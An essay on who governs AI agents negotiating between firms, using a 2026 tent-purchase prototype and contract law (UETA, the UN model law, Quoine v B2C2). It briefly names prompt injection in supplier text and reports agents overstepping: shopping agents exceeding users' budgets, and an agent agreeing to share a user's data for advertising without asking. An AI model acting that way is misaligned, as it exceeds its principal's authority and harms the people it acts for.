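# Whose oversight governs when two firms' AI agents negotiate with each other

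## How two firms' agents negotiate and what each side can see

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions, such as sending an offer or making a payment, without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to bargain over prices, delivery dates and contract terms, and a few have begun to connect theirs to other companies' agents. The firm or person an agent negotiates for is its principal, and the firm on the other side is the counterparty. Staff at each firm can inspect their own agent's instructions, reasoning and records but not the other firm's, so nobody can inspect both agents. It is an open question in AI governance and commercial law who should govern such a negotiation and with what powers.

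For decades, companies have used software to place orders with each other on terms that people negotiated once and wrote down as rules, such as buying a set number of units at the contract price when stock falls below a certain level. A negotiating agent works out the terms itself, on the spot, against software whose owner wants the opposite result.

### A purchase of 100 tents

In 2026 a group of engineers built a prototype of a negotiation between two firms' agents to find out where it fails, and published the results in the MACH Alliance's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's*. The alliance is a non-profit technology advocacy group, and Techzine's *MACH negotiates tighter trust in agent to agent connections* lists PayPal, MongoDB and Google Cloud among its members.

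The buyer is a fictional retailer, Meridian Crossing, that needs 100 more three-season tents. Its agent may pay up to $94 a tent and must keep that limit secret from every supplier. This limit is the retailer's reserve price, and a seller's reserve price is the lowest it will accept. Four supplier agents, each representing a different company, can fill the order. Summit's agent lowers its price steadily and will go as low as $86. Cascade's starts lower and drops faster, but stops at $89. Alpine's barely lowers its price and stops at $95, a dollar more than the retailer can pay. RidgeLine advertises the lowest prices.

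A deal runs in six steps, starting with a search of a directory where suppliers list their product, quantity, lead time and a web address for their agent. A malicious supplier could list an address that points the retailer's software at one of the retailer's own internal systems, so the buying agent checks each address against an approved list before calling it. The engineers also came to distrust the supplier's text, since it reaches the language model and may carry a hidden instruction, an attack called prompt injection.

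The retailer's agent then checks the supplier's credentials. The supplier's identifier must lead to a real cryptographic key, an issuer the retailer trusts must have signed the credentials, and one of them must authorise the supplier's agent to commit the supplier. RidgeLine fails these checks, so it never receives a message, even though it has the best prices.

The other three pass, and the buying agent negotiates with each of them separately at the same time. It keeps a list of their quotes and uses one supplier's price to press another while there are still rounds left. In the fourth step, comparison, the agent accepts no offer until every supplier has given a final answer. When the engineers removed this rule, the order went to whichever supplier replied first. No alarm went off, because the agent had closed a valid deal with a verified supplier at a permitted price.

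In the standard run, Cascade's offer was $91.68 a tent and Summit's final offer was $92.24. The agent committed to Cascade, turned the others down and opened a payment of $9,168 for the whole order. A person must approve any payment above $9,100 before money moves, and the engineers chose that threshold so that the standard run would always stop for approval. When language models did the bargaining and prices varied, between 53% and 64% of runs stopped for approval, and in the rest the payment went through without it.

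The retailer paid $91.68 per unit. Cascade, its chosen supplier, had a floor of $89, and Summit, the cheapest supplier, had a floor of $86, so the retailer paid $268 more for the order than Cascade would have accepted and $568 more than Summit would have. The engineers can calculate this because they wrote both sides. An employee of a real retailer would not know the suppliers' floors, and the price would look respectable against the retailer's ceiling of $94.

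In an earlier version of the prototype, which had no competitive supplier, the buying agent settled at an average of $91.88 and paid $94, the most it was allowed to pay, in 3 of 20 runs. The engineers attributed this to the agent having no rival offer to use as leverage. Each of those three settlements was within policy, so a reviewer would have had to look at all 20 runs to see that the agent sometimes paid its limit.

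The result later reversed when the suppliers' agents also reasoned with a language model. Five identical runs all ended at exactly the lowest price the supplier would accept, because the suppliers never had a reason to walk away and the buyer could press them without penalty. The engineers then gave each supplier private circumstances, such as how badly it needed the deal, whether another buyer was waiting and how close the end of the quarter was. The buying agent's apparent skill therefore depended heavily on facts about the suppliers that its owner would not know.

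The samples of twenty and five runs are small, and one team wrote all the agents and picked the floors, so the dollar figures are not a reliable forecast of what real firms would pay. The prototype is still useful because its makers could see both sides of the negotiation.

### What crosses between the firms

Suppose the retailer and Cascade were real companies. Their staff could see the following.

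| | The retailer's staff | Cascade's staff |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's instructions to its agent, including the $94 ceiling | Yes | No |
| Cascade's instructions to its agent, including the $89 floor | No | Yes |
| The reasoning of the retailer's model | Yes, as far as the system logs it | No |
| The reasoning of Cascade's model | No | Yes, as far as the system logs it |
| Messages between the two agents | Yes | Yes |
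| The retailer's talks with Summit and Alpine | Yes | No |
| The retailer's signed record | Yes | Only if the retailer hands it over |
| Cascade's signed record | Only if Cascade hands it over | Yes |

The two firms share the messages and very little else, partly for engineering reasons. The prototype used the Agent2Agent messaging standard, which treats the agent at the other end as opaque. A developer who connects to that agent does not get its tools, memory, model or internal plan (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

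Suppose Cascade's agent sends a signed message calling $91.68 its final price. The signature proves that the agent sent those words, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have gone $2.68 lower. That depends on Cascade's instructions and on whatever its model worked out before writing. The retailer's staff can doubt the message, but they have no document to check it against.

Each firm needs some secrecy to bargain at all, so this is not a fault that more openness would cure. If the retailer let Cascade read its agent's reasoning, Cascade would learn the $94 ceiling and have little reason to offer less. Any proposal to let somebody see both sides has to keep such figures secret during the negotiation, either by choosing an observer who will not pass them on or by opening the files only once the deal is over.

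Keeping figures secret also takes work, because an agent explains itself in prose and can reveal a private number as it does so. The engineers wrote an automatic test that rejects any version of the software in which a private figure appears in an outgoing message or a prompt. The test compares numerical values rather than text, because language models write sums of money in many ways. It caught one figure written as "9.168k", and once in the wide digits used in East Asian typography.

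The two firms share no log or database. Each keeps a signed record of its own half of the conversation, with entries chained together so that later edits can be detected. Anyone who compares the two records can prove the deal, since the offer in one and the acceptance in the other contain identical terms. This settles disputes about what the agents agreed to, but a complaint that the price was bad or that one agent misled the other depends on the rows of the table where only one firm has a "yes".

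### Before, during and after

A reviewer is a person at one firm who sets, watches, approves or later checks what that firm's agent does. Reviewers' jobs differ considerably depending on when they get involved.

Before the negotiation, the reviewer writes the mandate, which sets the limits within which the agent may commit its principal. The retailer's mandate in the prototype holds the price it will pay at each volume, the ceiling, and a total budget shared across all its open negotiations. Commercial products work similarly. Pactum, which sells negotiating software to large buyers, describes in *Capture savings* an agent that approaches hundreds of small suppliers at once and settles terms within limits the client sets.

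During the negotiation, the retailer's agent accepts offers within its mandate by itself and escalates any others to a person to decide. The retailer also has a kill switch that stops every live negotiation and withdraws permission to pay on any deal that has not yet closed.

People audit negotiations after they end, which is the slowest kind of oversight. The engineers expect a firm whose agent struck a poor bargain to find out at the quarterly spending review, if at all. The prototype records every negotiation that ends, including those that failed or ran out of time, on the reasoning that auditors ask about exactly those.

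The $9,100 threshold comes too late for a person to oversee the negotiation, because the agent has already accepted Cascade's offer by the time the person sees the request for $9,168. Refusing the request would withhold the payment but leave the acceptance in place. A firm that wants a person to judge the deal itself has to put the pause before the agent commits. Even then, the price would be under the ceiling and the lowest from three verified suppliers, so the person would need some other reason to refuse.

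### Stopping, binding, paying and inspecting

When people ask who "controls" an agent, they could mean who may stop it, whom its acts bind, who pays if it does harm, or who may inspect the records. These can be different parties, as they are in the purchase of the tents.

The retailer's staff can stop their own agent at any time but not Cascade's, although they can end the negotiation by withdrawing. They can also refuse the payment, but the retailer may still owe Cascade for 100 tents. Whether it does depends on attribution, the legal step of treating an automated system's actions as those of a particular firm. The credential that authorises an agent to commit its employer is evidence for attribution, and contract law determines how much weight it carries.

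Revilla and Saenz (2025) write in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that when an AI tool makes a mistake, the company is responsible, not the software. This rightly stops a firm from blaming its own program, but it does not settle which of two firms should bear the loss when one firm's agent has misled the other's. A retailer could be bound by its agent's acceptance and still have a claim against Cascade for the way Cascade's agent obtained it.

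Each firm can open its own records but needs consent, or an order from someone with the authority to give one, to open the other's. A right to inspect records doesn't include any of the other powers, so an outside body might hold every message both agents sent and still be unable to stop either of them. Arguments over oversight easily go wrong when one side is talking about who should be able to stop the agents and the other about who should pay for any losses.

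### How far practice has come

Much of what the trade press calls AI negotiation has an AI on only one side. Walmart is the standard example. It has more than 100,000 suppliers, too many for its buyers to bargain with individually, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms that often nobody had negotiated. According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, Walmart responded with a chatbot that "negotiates with human suppliers". In a pilot summarised by ProcureCon Supply Chain, an industry conference, Walmart invited 100 small suppliers and the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, in 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and gained an average of 35 extra days to pay. By 2023 Pactum, which supplies the software, claimed to be negotiating with 2,000 Walmart suppliers at once and achieving average savings of 3%, as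 FOX Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reported.

In July 2026, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* listed Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as running AI negotiators at scale, on binding terms. Revilla and Saenz distinguish three stages of automation. In the assisted stage, the software drafts and advises. In the semi-autonomous stage, it settles some terms while people keep the critical decisions. In the fully autonomous stage, it negotiates from start to finish within limits. They place Maersk in the semi-autonomous stage because a human expert approves the final agreement. They count Walmart as fully autonomous for some frequently purchased, low-margin goods, where the software negotiates replenishment terms without human approval.

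Walmart's experience applies only in part to a negotiation between two agents. A supplier's sales manager who gets a strange message from a chatbot can stop, call someone, or wait before replying. Replacing that manager with an agent removes a human check that Walmart never had to design, because the supplier's own employee provided it.

AI agents have negotiated with each other far more often in research than in commerce. PYMNTS reported on an MIT-led study, run as a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents from over 40 countries. Of the few commercial cases, the most prominent recent one comes from Russia.

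On 27 November 2026 Sber, Russia's largest bank, announced that an agent acting for PhosAgro, a Russian fertiliser company, had bought 100 tonnes of an ore-processing chemical from an Indian supplier's agent for more than 30 million rupees. Chugueva (2026), in *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua from Sber's conference in Moscow, named the seller as Pharcos, gave the value as about $322,596 and wrote that the agents had "autonomously negotiated and executed" the deal. The Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ reported the bank's description of the procedure in *ИИ-агенты из России и Индии провели трансграничную сделку на платформе "Сбера"* (2026). The buyer's agent asks the supplier's agent for a quotation, and the two agree on the price, quantity and other delivery terms. Each agent is verified and acts within the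 powers its company gave it. Bank identification and digital signatures let both sides check who is negotiating and in whose name.

ПРАЙМ worked from the bank's press release, and Chugueva reported from an exhibition that the bank hosted. Neither reports whether a person at either company approved the final terms, how many offers the agents exchanged, or whether the two firms had settled the main points beforehand. Without those details, the deal is reasonable evidence that agents on both sides can take a six-figure order from enquiry to agreed terms, but weak evidence that the people at PhosAgro and Pharcos left the negotiation to them.

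Sber's figures for wider use also need some care, because they don't measure how many firms' agents negotiate with each other. More than 2,000 companies use GigaCowork, its platform for building agents, according to *Сбер научил ИИ-агентов договариваться и заключать сделки* (2026), a report on the same conference by the regional agency Псковское агентство информации. Staff at those companies set up agents for their own departments and specify when an agent must get a person's agreement. Agents of different firms meet in GigaNetwork, a separate system that the bank was still adding to the platform at the time. The bank's first deputy chairman, Alexander Vedyakhin, told the newspaper Ведомости, in *Скоро ИИ-агенты могут стать привычными участниками сделок, особенно в корпоративном сегменте* (2026), that agents may "soon" become usual participants in deals, so even the bank selling the service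 does not claim that they are usual now.

### Four views of who should govern

There have been too few of these deals for a standard practice to emerge, and four views compete. The simplest is that each firm should govern its own agent and answer for whatever it does. A second is that the two firms should first sign a framework agreement, a contract that sets the rules for later deals between their agents. A third is that a neutral third party should record both sides of the negotiation, since neither firm can see all of it or has much reason to trust the other's account. The fourth is that public authorities must monitor these negotiations, because agents may collude, coordinating in ways that harm customers, rivals or even the firms they act for. Two firms that are content with a deal will seldom report it.

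## The view that each firm answers for its own agent

The simplest of the four views is that a firm must honour whatever its agent agrees to in a negotiation. The retailer in the tent purchase would owe Cascade for 100 tents at $91.68 because its agent accepted that price, even though no employee had read the offer.

Supporters of this view argue that each firm should answer for its own agent because it controls the agent and profits from it. The retailer chose its agent, set the $94 ceiling and keeps whatever the agent saves, while Cascade had no say in any of that. Only the retailer could have tested the agent more thoroughly, lowered its ceiling or required a person to approve the deal before the agent accepted. Making the retailer pay for its agent's mistakes gives it a reason to take those precautions. If Cascade had to pay for them, it would need to investigate each buyer's software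 before selling anything, even though it can see only the messages.

Holding each firm responsible for its own agent also lets both firms keep their secrets. To decide who owes what, a court needs the messages, which both firms hold, and the credentials that tie each agent to its owner. Nobody outside a firm has to read its agent's reasoning or learn its reserve price. Companies already deal with each other's human staff this way. A supplier who takes an order from a purchasing manager doesn't ask to see the manager's instructions, and would object if the buyer later refused to pay because the manager had misread them.

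I doubt many firms would object to answering for their own agents in ordinary deals. Most of the legal argument is about cases where an agent agrees to something its owner would never have approved.

### Contracts that nobody read

American lawyers settled the basic question of who answers for a software agent before language models existed. In 1999, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* for states to adopt. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or answer a message without a person reviewing it.

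The act applies only if both parties have agreed to do business electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from their conduct. Section 9 attributes an electronic message to a firm if sending it was the firm's act, and the official comments count the acts of a firm's electronic agent as the firm's own, just as they do the acts of its human employees. Section 14 lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* has that clause word for word. Ordinary contract law still determines what the terms mean and whether they are enforceable.

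The drafters held that the intention behind a contract comes from programming the machine and putting it to use, even if nobody at either firm intended that particular contract. Their example was a carmaker whose computer orders parts from a supplier's computer when the order falls within limits that people at both companies have set. Their position is easy to accept in that case because somebody decided in advance what the computer should order and when.

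The drafters knew the example might become outdated. They wrote in the comments that AI could one day produce electronic agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to courts to interpret the definition accordingly. So a language model that bargains probably counts as an electronic agent, but the drafters didn't work out what happens when one agrees to something nobody had in mind.

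Congress passed a federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act, in June 2000. Under its main clause, which the web-agent company TinyFish quotes in a commentary, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress didn't define what makes an action attributable, and the Senate report on an earlier version of the bill left the matter to the common law. The state act goes a little further, because its drafters spelled out that an electronic agent's acts are its user's. E-SIGN also lets qualifying state laws "modify, limit or supersede" its main provisions, as Wittie explains, so in most of the country the state act is the one to read first.

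The retailer would be unlikely to avoid the purchase at $91.68 under either statute. It deployed the agent and gave it a credential to commit the company, and the price was within the agent's mandate.

### Errors with a machine on each side

Section 10 of the state act deals with errors. Its most generous rule lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent cancel the result, if the agent gave them no chance to correct the mistake and they report it promptly and return what they received. The rule protects only individuals, so it doesn't help a firm whose agent makes an error while negotiating with another firm's agent. The drafters call that a "system error" and leave it to other rules.

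Another rule applies when two firms have agreed in advance on a way to catch errors. Suppose the retailer and Cascade agreed that each agent would repeat the quantity back before an order counted. The retailer's agent orders 100 tents, but a transmission error changes the order to 1,000. The retailer may disown the larger order if its agent followed the procedure, Cascade's agent skipped it, and the check would have caught the change. If the firms never agreed on a check, or the check would have missed the problem, the general law of mistake and any contract between the firms govern the dispute.

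This offers little protection, because the section covers only changes and errors in transmission. When an agent overpays, the message it generated usually arrives intact. When the prototype's buying agent paid the full $94 in some of its early runs, a test for garbled messages would have found nothing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* confirms that the act applies when these agents make errors, and notes that companies offering them also rely on contract terms, error-prevention features and logs.

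### The UN model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) writes model laws that countries can copy into their own statutes. It adopted one on automated contracting in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, describes it as an attempt to fill a gap in UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce, which did not adequately address AI's autonomy. The model law applies to any automated system, meaning a computer system that can act without requiring human review. In the official guide, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that this includes AI systems that can give different outputs for the same input.

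Under article 5, a court may not deny a contract's validity solely because no person reviewed it. The word "solely" leaves other objections available. If the retailer and Cascade had a contract that required a person to approve every order, Cascade could still object that nobody had approved the order.

Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the two firms have agreed on their own procedure. The user doesn't need to have known about the particular action. To identify the user, UNCITRAL suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits from its actions, as well as the nature of the contract and trade practice. Much the same facts support the view that each firm answers for its own agent.

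The article is particularly useful when a firm rents its agent. Walmart negotiates through software from Pactum, so a supplier might wonder which of the two it has a deal with. UNCITRAL wrote the rule expecting that a third party would often run the system, and the factors point to Walmart, the buyer. Walmart could still have a claim against Pactum if the software were defective, but the supplier wouldn't have to wait for that claim to be resolved before getting paid.

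Paragraph 3 of the article also bars a firm from disowning its agent's action merely because the outcome was unexpected. Paragraph 4 separates attribution from its legal consequences. Suppose Cascade's agent falsely writes that three other retailers are competing for the tents. Attribution makes that Cascade's statement, and the law of misrepresentation decides whether Cascade owes anything for it.

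Under Article 10, a firm that breaks a law or fails to perform a contract can't defend itself solely on the ground that it used an automated system, unless another law allows it to.

It is harder to say where any of this is in force. An overview of enactments that UNCITRAL (2026) published on 1 September has columns for eleven model laws but not for this one, so it names no enacting state, though a legislature may have borrowed the wording without UNCITRAL recording it. When UNCITRAL adopted the new law, more than 90 states had already enacted its 1996 law on electronic commerce. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* explains that the Commonwealth has written a model law on digital trade to help its members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one. For now, a court with a dispute between two agents would almost certainly apply its own country's contract law, perhaps with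 the UN text as a guide.

### Two agents agree on an absurd price

Suppose Cascade's agent misplaces a decimal point and offers the tents at $9.17 each, well below Cascade's minimum of $89, and the retailer's agent accepts at once. When Cascade's staff find out, they refuse to deliver, and the retailer insists on the agreed price.

Under article 7, the offer is Cascade's, however strange it is. Article 8 might protect Cascade, because it covers unexpected actions, meaning acts by an automated system that the firm using it couldn't reasonably have foreseen. But article 8 is optional, and UNCITRAL printed all of it in square brackets. Some negotiators thought that existing contract law could already handle unexpected actions and that a special rule might interfere with it. Others thought that some countries would find a special rule useful.

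In a country that adopted the article, the retailer could not rely on the offer if two things were true:

- Cascade could not reasonably have expected its agent to make the offer.
- The retailer knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that Cascade didn't expect it.

The first issue is Cascade's expectations, which are judged objectively, so testimony from its staff that they were shocked isn't enough. A court would look at the type of deal, the custom of the trade and any earlier dealings between the firms. According to UNCITRAL's guide, participants in the drafting had in mind outcomes that a party would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms. A price of about a tenth of the floor clearly fits that description.

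The retailer can answer that Cascade should have expected trouble, because everybody knows that these systems sometimes exceed their limits. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, writes that "the unexpected is to be expected of AI" and describes a study in which shopping agents looking for a phone went substantially over the user's maximum budget 10% of the time, and closer to 20% when the budget was mid-range.

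I don't think a court should accept this. UNCITRAL aimed the article mainly at AI systems whose output is hard to predict, and if that unpredictability alone could defeat a claim, the article would protect almost nobody it was meant for. The guide focuses on the particular action, so it is better to ask whether Cascade should have expected an offer like $9.17 than whether it should have expected its agent to fail somehow.

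The retailer's knowledge is easier to establish. Nobody there saw the offer before the agent accepted it, so nobody actually knew anything was wrong. But a reasonable person in the retailer's position would have known, because Summit was asking $92.24. That is enough to meet the knowledge requirement, so Cascade gets out of the deal.

If the price were $80 instead, it would still be $9 below Cascade's floor. If that floor was a firm instruction, Cascade may well persuade a court that it couldn't have expected the offer. But the retailer doesn't know the floor. It sees a price 13% below Summit's, which could be a clearance sale, so it would probably keep its tents. Article 8 helps when a price looks wrong to the other party, but many serious mistakes won't look wrong because reserve prices are secret.

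Nor would it help a retailer whose agent paid $94, because the retailer had authorised that price itself.

Using the article would also probably require Cascade to produce its agent's instructions and logs to show that $9.17 was unexpected, and the guide leaves the burden of proof to other law. So the claim that no outsider needs to look inside an agent holds for ordinary deals but much less so for disputed ones. Still, Cascade would be choosing to open its own files, after the negotiation had finished.

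### Whose knowledge counts

Under Article 8, a court can imagine a reasonable person who was watching, but contract law often depends on what a real person knew. In many legal systems, a firm can escape a contract if it was mistaken about the terms and the other side knew it. That rule is hard to apply when the other side was a computer. UNCITRAL's working group considered a general rule on a party's state of mind, and one suggestion was to infer it from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone switched it on. UNCITRAL eventually left the question to judges.

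Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a dispute over trades made by computer programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. A technical problem cut the exchange off from outside market prices, and B2C2's program began quoting a fallback price its programmer had set. The same problem caused the exchange to close other traders' positions automatically at the best price available on it, which was B2C2's fallback. B2C2 received millions of dollars' worth of bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. According to Gilbert + Tobin, Quoine argued that human traders would have spotted the mistake, and that a court should treat the programs like legal agents and attribute their knowledge to the people using them.

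Four of the five judges disagreed. Because the programs were deterministic and did exactly what their programmers had written, the judges regarded them as "mere machines" with no knowledge of their own. They considered the programmer's knowledge instead, from the time of writing the program up to the time of the trades. They asked whether B2C2's programmer had known, or should have known, that only a trader making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and had meant to take advantage of it. They found that he hadn't, and B2C2 won. They also thought the other traders had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, rather than about the terms of the trades.

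Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He thought it made little sense to ask what the programmer believed about an event he hadn't foreseen, since he had written the program for a working market. Mance asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and how they came about. He concluded that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Mance would have allowed the trades to be undone.

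The majority's approach is hard to apply to a language model. Nobody wrote a rule telling the retailer's agent to accept $9.17. Its "programmer" could be the laboratory that trained the model, the engineers who connected it to the purchasing system or the reviewer who wrote the mandate, and none of them had thought about Cascade's decimal point. If a court looked only at what those people knew, the retailer would keep the tents and benefit from never having considered what its agent should do with a suspiciously low offer, which is a bad incentive. TinyFish notes that the court explicitly built its reasoning for deterministic programs, so a later court is free to take a different approach.

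Mance's approach gives the same result as article 8 in the tent case, and it seems the better starting point for agents that bargain. But it makes contracts less certain, because a judge would decide months later what a reasonable trader would have thought, and in a volatile market a price that looks absurd may be genuine. This uncertainty worries me less for camping equipment than it would for bitcoin.

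### A tool or a legal agent

An alternative is to apply the rules for human agents to AI agents. Fischer, in *Computers as Agents*, and Kerr, in *Spirits in the Material World*, both proposed versions of this in the early years of electronic commerce. Deborah DeMott, who was the reporter for the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law, argues against applying those rules in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026).

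*A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) sets out DeMott's argument that agency is a relationship between two persons who have consented to it. The agent owes the principal loyalty, submits to the principal's control and must answer for losses, which presupposes that the agent has assets of its own. Software has no legal capacity, however complex it becomes, unless a legislature grants it. DeMott therefore calls an AI agent "an instrumentality", a thing that its developer made and its user deployed.

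If the retailer employs a human buyer with a ceiling of $94, and the buyer signs with Cascade at $97, the buyer has acted without actual authority. But if the retailer's own conduct gave Cascade good reason to believe that the buyer could sign, the buyer had what lawyers call apparent authority, and the retailer must pay. Cascade isn't bound by a secret instruction it had no way of seeing. The retailer can then pursue the buyer for disobeying.

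If an AI agent signs at $97, the retailer must normally pay because it used the agent, and it then has nobody to pursue except perhaps the vendor. A firm that replaces its buyers with software therefore owes its counterparties as much as before, but no longer has a buyer to pursue for exceeding the price ceiling. This is a good reason to have the payment system enforce the ceiling instead of relying on the model to follow it.

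DeMott would still let courts use apparent authority by analogy when a firm holds its software out to others. The credential that authorises the retailer's agent to commit the retailer looks like a clear case of holding out. Mik doubts that the doctrine fits, because it depends on an outsider believing that it is dealing with someone else's representative, and a customer on a shop's website rarely thinks of the shop and its chatbot as two parties. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares and treated the chatbot as part of the website. Mik expects the doctrine to be even harder to apply between two AI agents, and considers it unnecessary because a tool's user is responsible without it. Mik seems right, and the credential can instead serve as evidence of who was using the agent and for what.

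Agency law would also bring in a rule that few companies would welcome. A principal normally counts as knowing whatever its agent knows that matters to the agent's job. DeMott acknowledges that applying this rule to software might make lawsuits simpler, because a counterparty wouldn't have to prove what any employee had read. The retailer would count as knowing about every quote its agent had received, and $9.17 would look absurd next to the others. But it would also count as knowing every sentence in every document a supplier had ever sent the agent. Mik points out that the rule was made for human memories, and that what a neural network has stored is difficult to extract. A court can reach the same answer about the $9.17 without this rule, by asking what a reasonable buyer would have noticed.

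### Vague instructions and unpredictable agents

The legal scholar Lauren Scholz objects to assuming that a firm intends what its agent agrees to just because it uses the agent. In a passage that Gilbert + Tobin quotes, Scholz argues that vague instructions don't show the intent that a contractual promise requires.

The tent mandate is specific about price. But suppose the retailer had told its agent to get 100 tents on good terms and handle the details, and the agent accepted a clause obliging the retailer to buy all its tents from Cascade for three years. The retailer meant to buy tents, but it is hard to identify any point at which it meant to give up every other supplier. Similarly, in an experiment that TinyFish describes, researchers told an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website, and the agent also consented to sharing the user's data for advertising. It had concluded that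 the step was required and didn't ask anyone before agreeing.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin reply most directly in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so if responsibility depended on intention, a firm could avoid it by replacing people with software. They propose that the law apply objective standards, such as presuming that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its actions or requiring reasonable care. Contract law already tends to do this, because it judges parties by what their words and conduct convey, not by their private thoughts. A firm that deploys a contracting agent therefore can't plead that it didn't know what the agent was doing.

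This reply is strong when both parties are firms. Cascade can't see whether the retailer's instructions were precise or careless. If vague instructions made a contract void, the retailer would gain by giving them, because it could keep the good deals and disown the bad ones.

Another writer, Oliver, thinks the worry about intention is overdone. Oliver argues that setting up an AI program to make contracts is itself an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program proposes, so nobody needs to ask what the program believed or intended. This theory is appealingly simple, but it needs some adjustment when both firms have agents, since there are then two open offers and no person to accept either. A court would have to treat the agents' matching messages as the agreement, which section 14 of the US act already lets it do. The theory also still needs a rule about mistakes, because "whatever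 terms", taken literally, includes $9.17.

Scholz is also less opposed to the view than the objection suggests. Scholz would treat algorithms as "constructive agents" of the company, borrowing from agency law without making them persons, so that the company remains accountable. The remaining disagreement is about the legal route and about clauses like the three-year one. For such clauses, I think it should matter whether the seller had reason to know that a buyer would be unlikely to leave that commitment to an agent sent to buy 100 tents.

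According to TinyFish, a preliminary 1999 working-group memorandum to the people drafting the US act proposed treating an electronic agent's operations as its user's acts, but giving the user defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The approved act doesn't list these defences, but a firm can still argue that an intruder sent the message, and the official comments treat security procedures as evidence on that point. A counterparty that tricks the agent into sending the message is a different problem. The law of mistake also applies to some malfunctions.

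If a defence of lack of authority let the retailer rely on a limit that Cascade couldn't see, it would protect the retailer better than it protects the employer of a human buyer. A general defence of unpredictable operation would defeat the rule that each firm answers for its own agent, because every negotiation by a language model is unpredictable to some degree. Suppose the retailer agreed to $91.68 and a week later found the same tents for $86. It could claim that its agent had behaved unpredictably, and Cascade, with no access to the logs, would struggle to show otherwise. The retailer would in effect be free to cancel. This is the best argument for article 7(3) of the UN text, under which surprise alone is no reason to deny attribution. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conclusion about civil liability generally, from a white paper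 by Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics. The white paper concludes that a system's autonomy shouldn't by itself create a gap in responsibility.

Some scholars would move the harder cases from contract law to tort law, because they think tort law better suits bargaining with so little human review and so much uncertainty. A court might then ask whether the retailer had taken reasonable care with its agent. But the court would have to examine the agent to answer that, which would remove the privacy that made this view attractive. A careful retailer might also escape a bargain that Cascade had made in good faith.

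A firm answers for its agent's deals, including the disappointing ones, unless the other firm should have seen that something was wrong. A firm that wants more protection has to get the other firm to agree to it beforehand. The UN text allows this, because an agreement between the two firms overrides both the default rule on attribution and the exception for unexpected actions.

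## The view that the two firms should agree the rules in advance

Supporters of a framework agreement want the two firms to agree, before their agents start dealing, how large an order must be to need a person's approval, how quickly a firm must report a mistake, and which records to keep in case of a dispute. Contract law can make the retailer liable to Cascade for 100 tents, but it doesn't set these rules.

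Each firm controls only its own agent. The retailer can stop its agent from ordering more than 1,000 tents, but without an agreement it can't make Cascade query a larger order or keep its logs for three years. A signed agreement gives each firm an enforceable promise about software it can't inspect. The firms also know things a legislature doesn't, such as that an order for 5,000 tents might be routine for a national chain in March but ridiculous for a single shop in November.

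Article 7(1) of the UN model law gives the firms' own procedure for attributing their agents' actions priority over its default rule. UNCITRAL explains in its guide that this procedure can be in a framework contract or in the rules of a platform both firms have joined, and that it also covers offers the agents exchange before a deal. The firms cannot override mandatory law, so an agreement to fix prices would still be illegal.

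A contract is also quicker than a statute, because two companies could sign a framework agreement this month without waiting for a legislature to enact the model law. Courts have offered little guidance. MediaLaws' *Automated Contracting in Europe*, a commentary on a conference held in Münster in January 2025, reports that there are few cases and suggests that businesses often settle these disputes privately.

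### Trading partner agreements

Companies have solved a similar problem before. Electronic data interchange (EDI) is the exchange of orders, invoices and other standard messages directly between companies' computers. When it spread in the late 1980s, many laws still required signed paper, and nobody was sure that courts would enforce a contract made by two computers. Companies therefore signed trading partner agreements, which set the rules for their computers' messages.

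Fry, Boss and colleagues published a model agreement, *The Commercial Use of Electronic Data Interchange*, through the American Bar Association in 1990. UNCITRAL's *Electronic data interchange* (1991) compared it with eleven other model agreements and sets of guidelines, and found two main ways of dealing with legal requirements for paper documents. Some agreements defined an electronic message as a written document, others had both companies promise not to contest a contract on the ground that it was electronic, and the American model did both.

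The agreements also covered matters closer to supervision. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 19 October 1994* (1994) included a model agreement under which a sender could ask the receiver to acknowledge a message, normally within one business day. The receiver then couldn't act on the message until it had sent the acknowledgement. If no acknowledgement came in time, the sender could notify the receiver and treat the message as void. The receiver had to tell the sender and wait for instructions if its security checks found an error. Each company had to keep a complete record of the messages for at least three years.

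Doubts about the validity of electronic contracts prompted these agreements, but companies evidently still found it useful to agree on procedures after those doubts had passed. UN/CEFACT (2000), the UN's trade facilitation body, proposed a contractual model for electronic commerce more generally. Odette's *Model EDI Agreement* (2010) offered the car industry an updated version a decade after American statutes had recognised electronic contracts.

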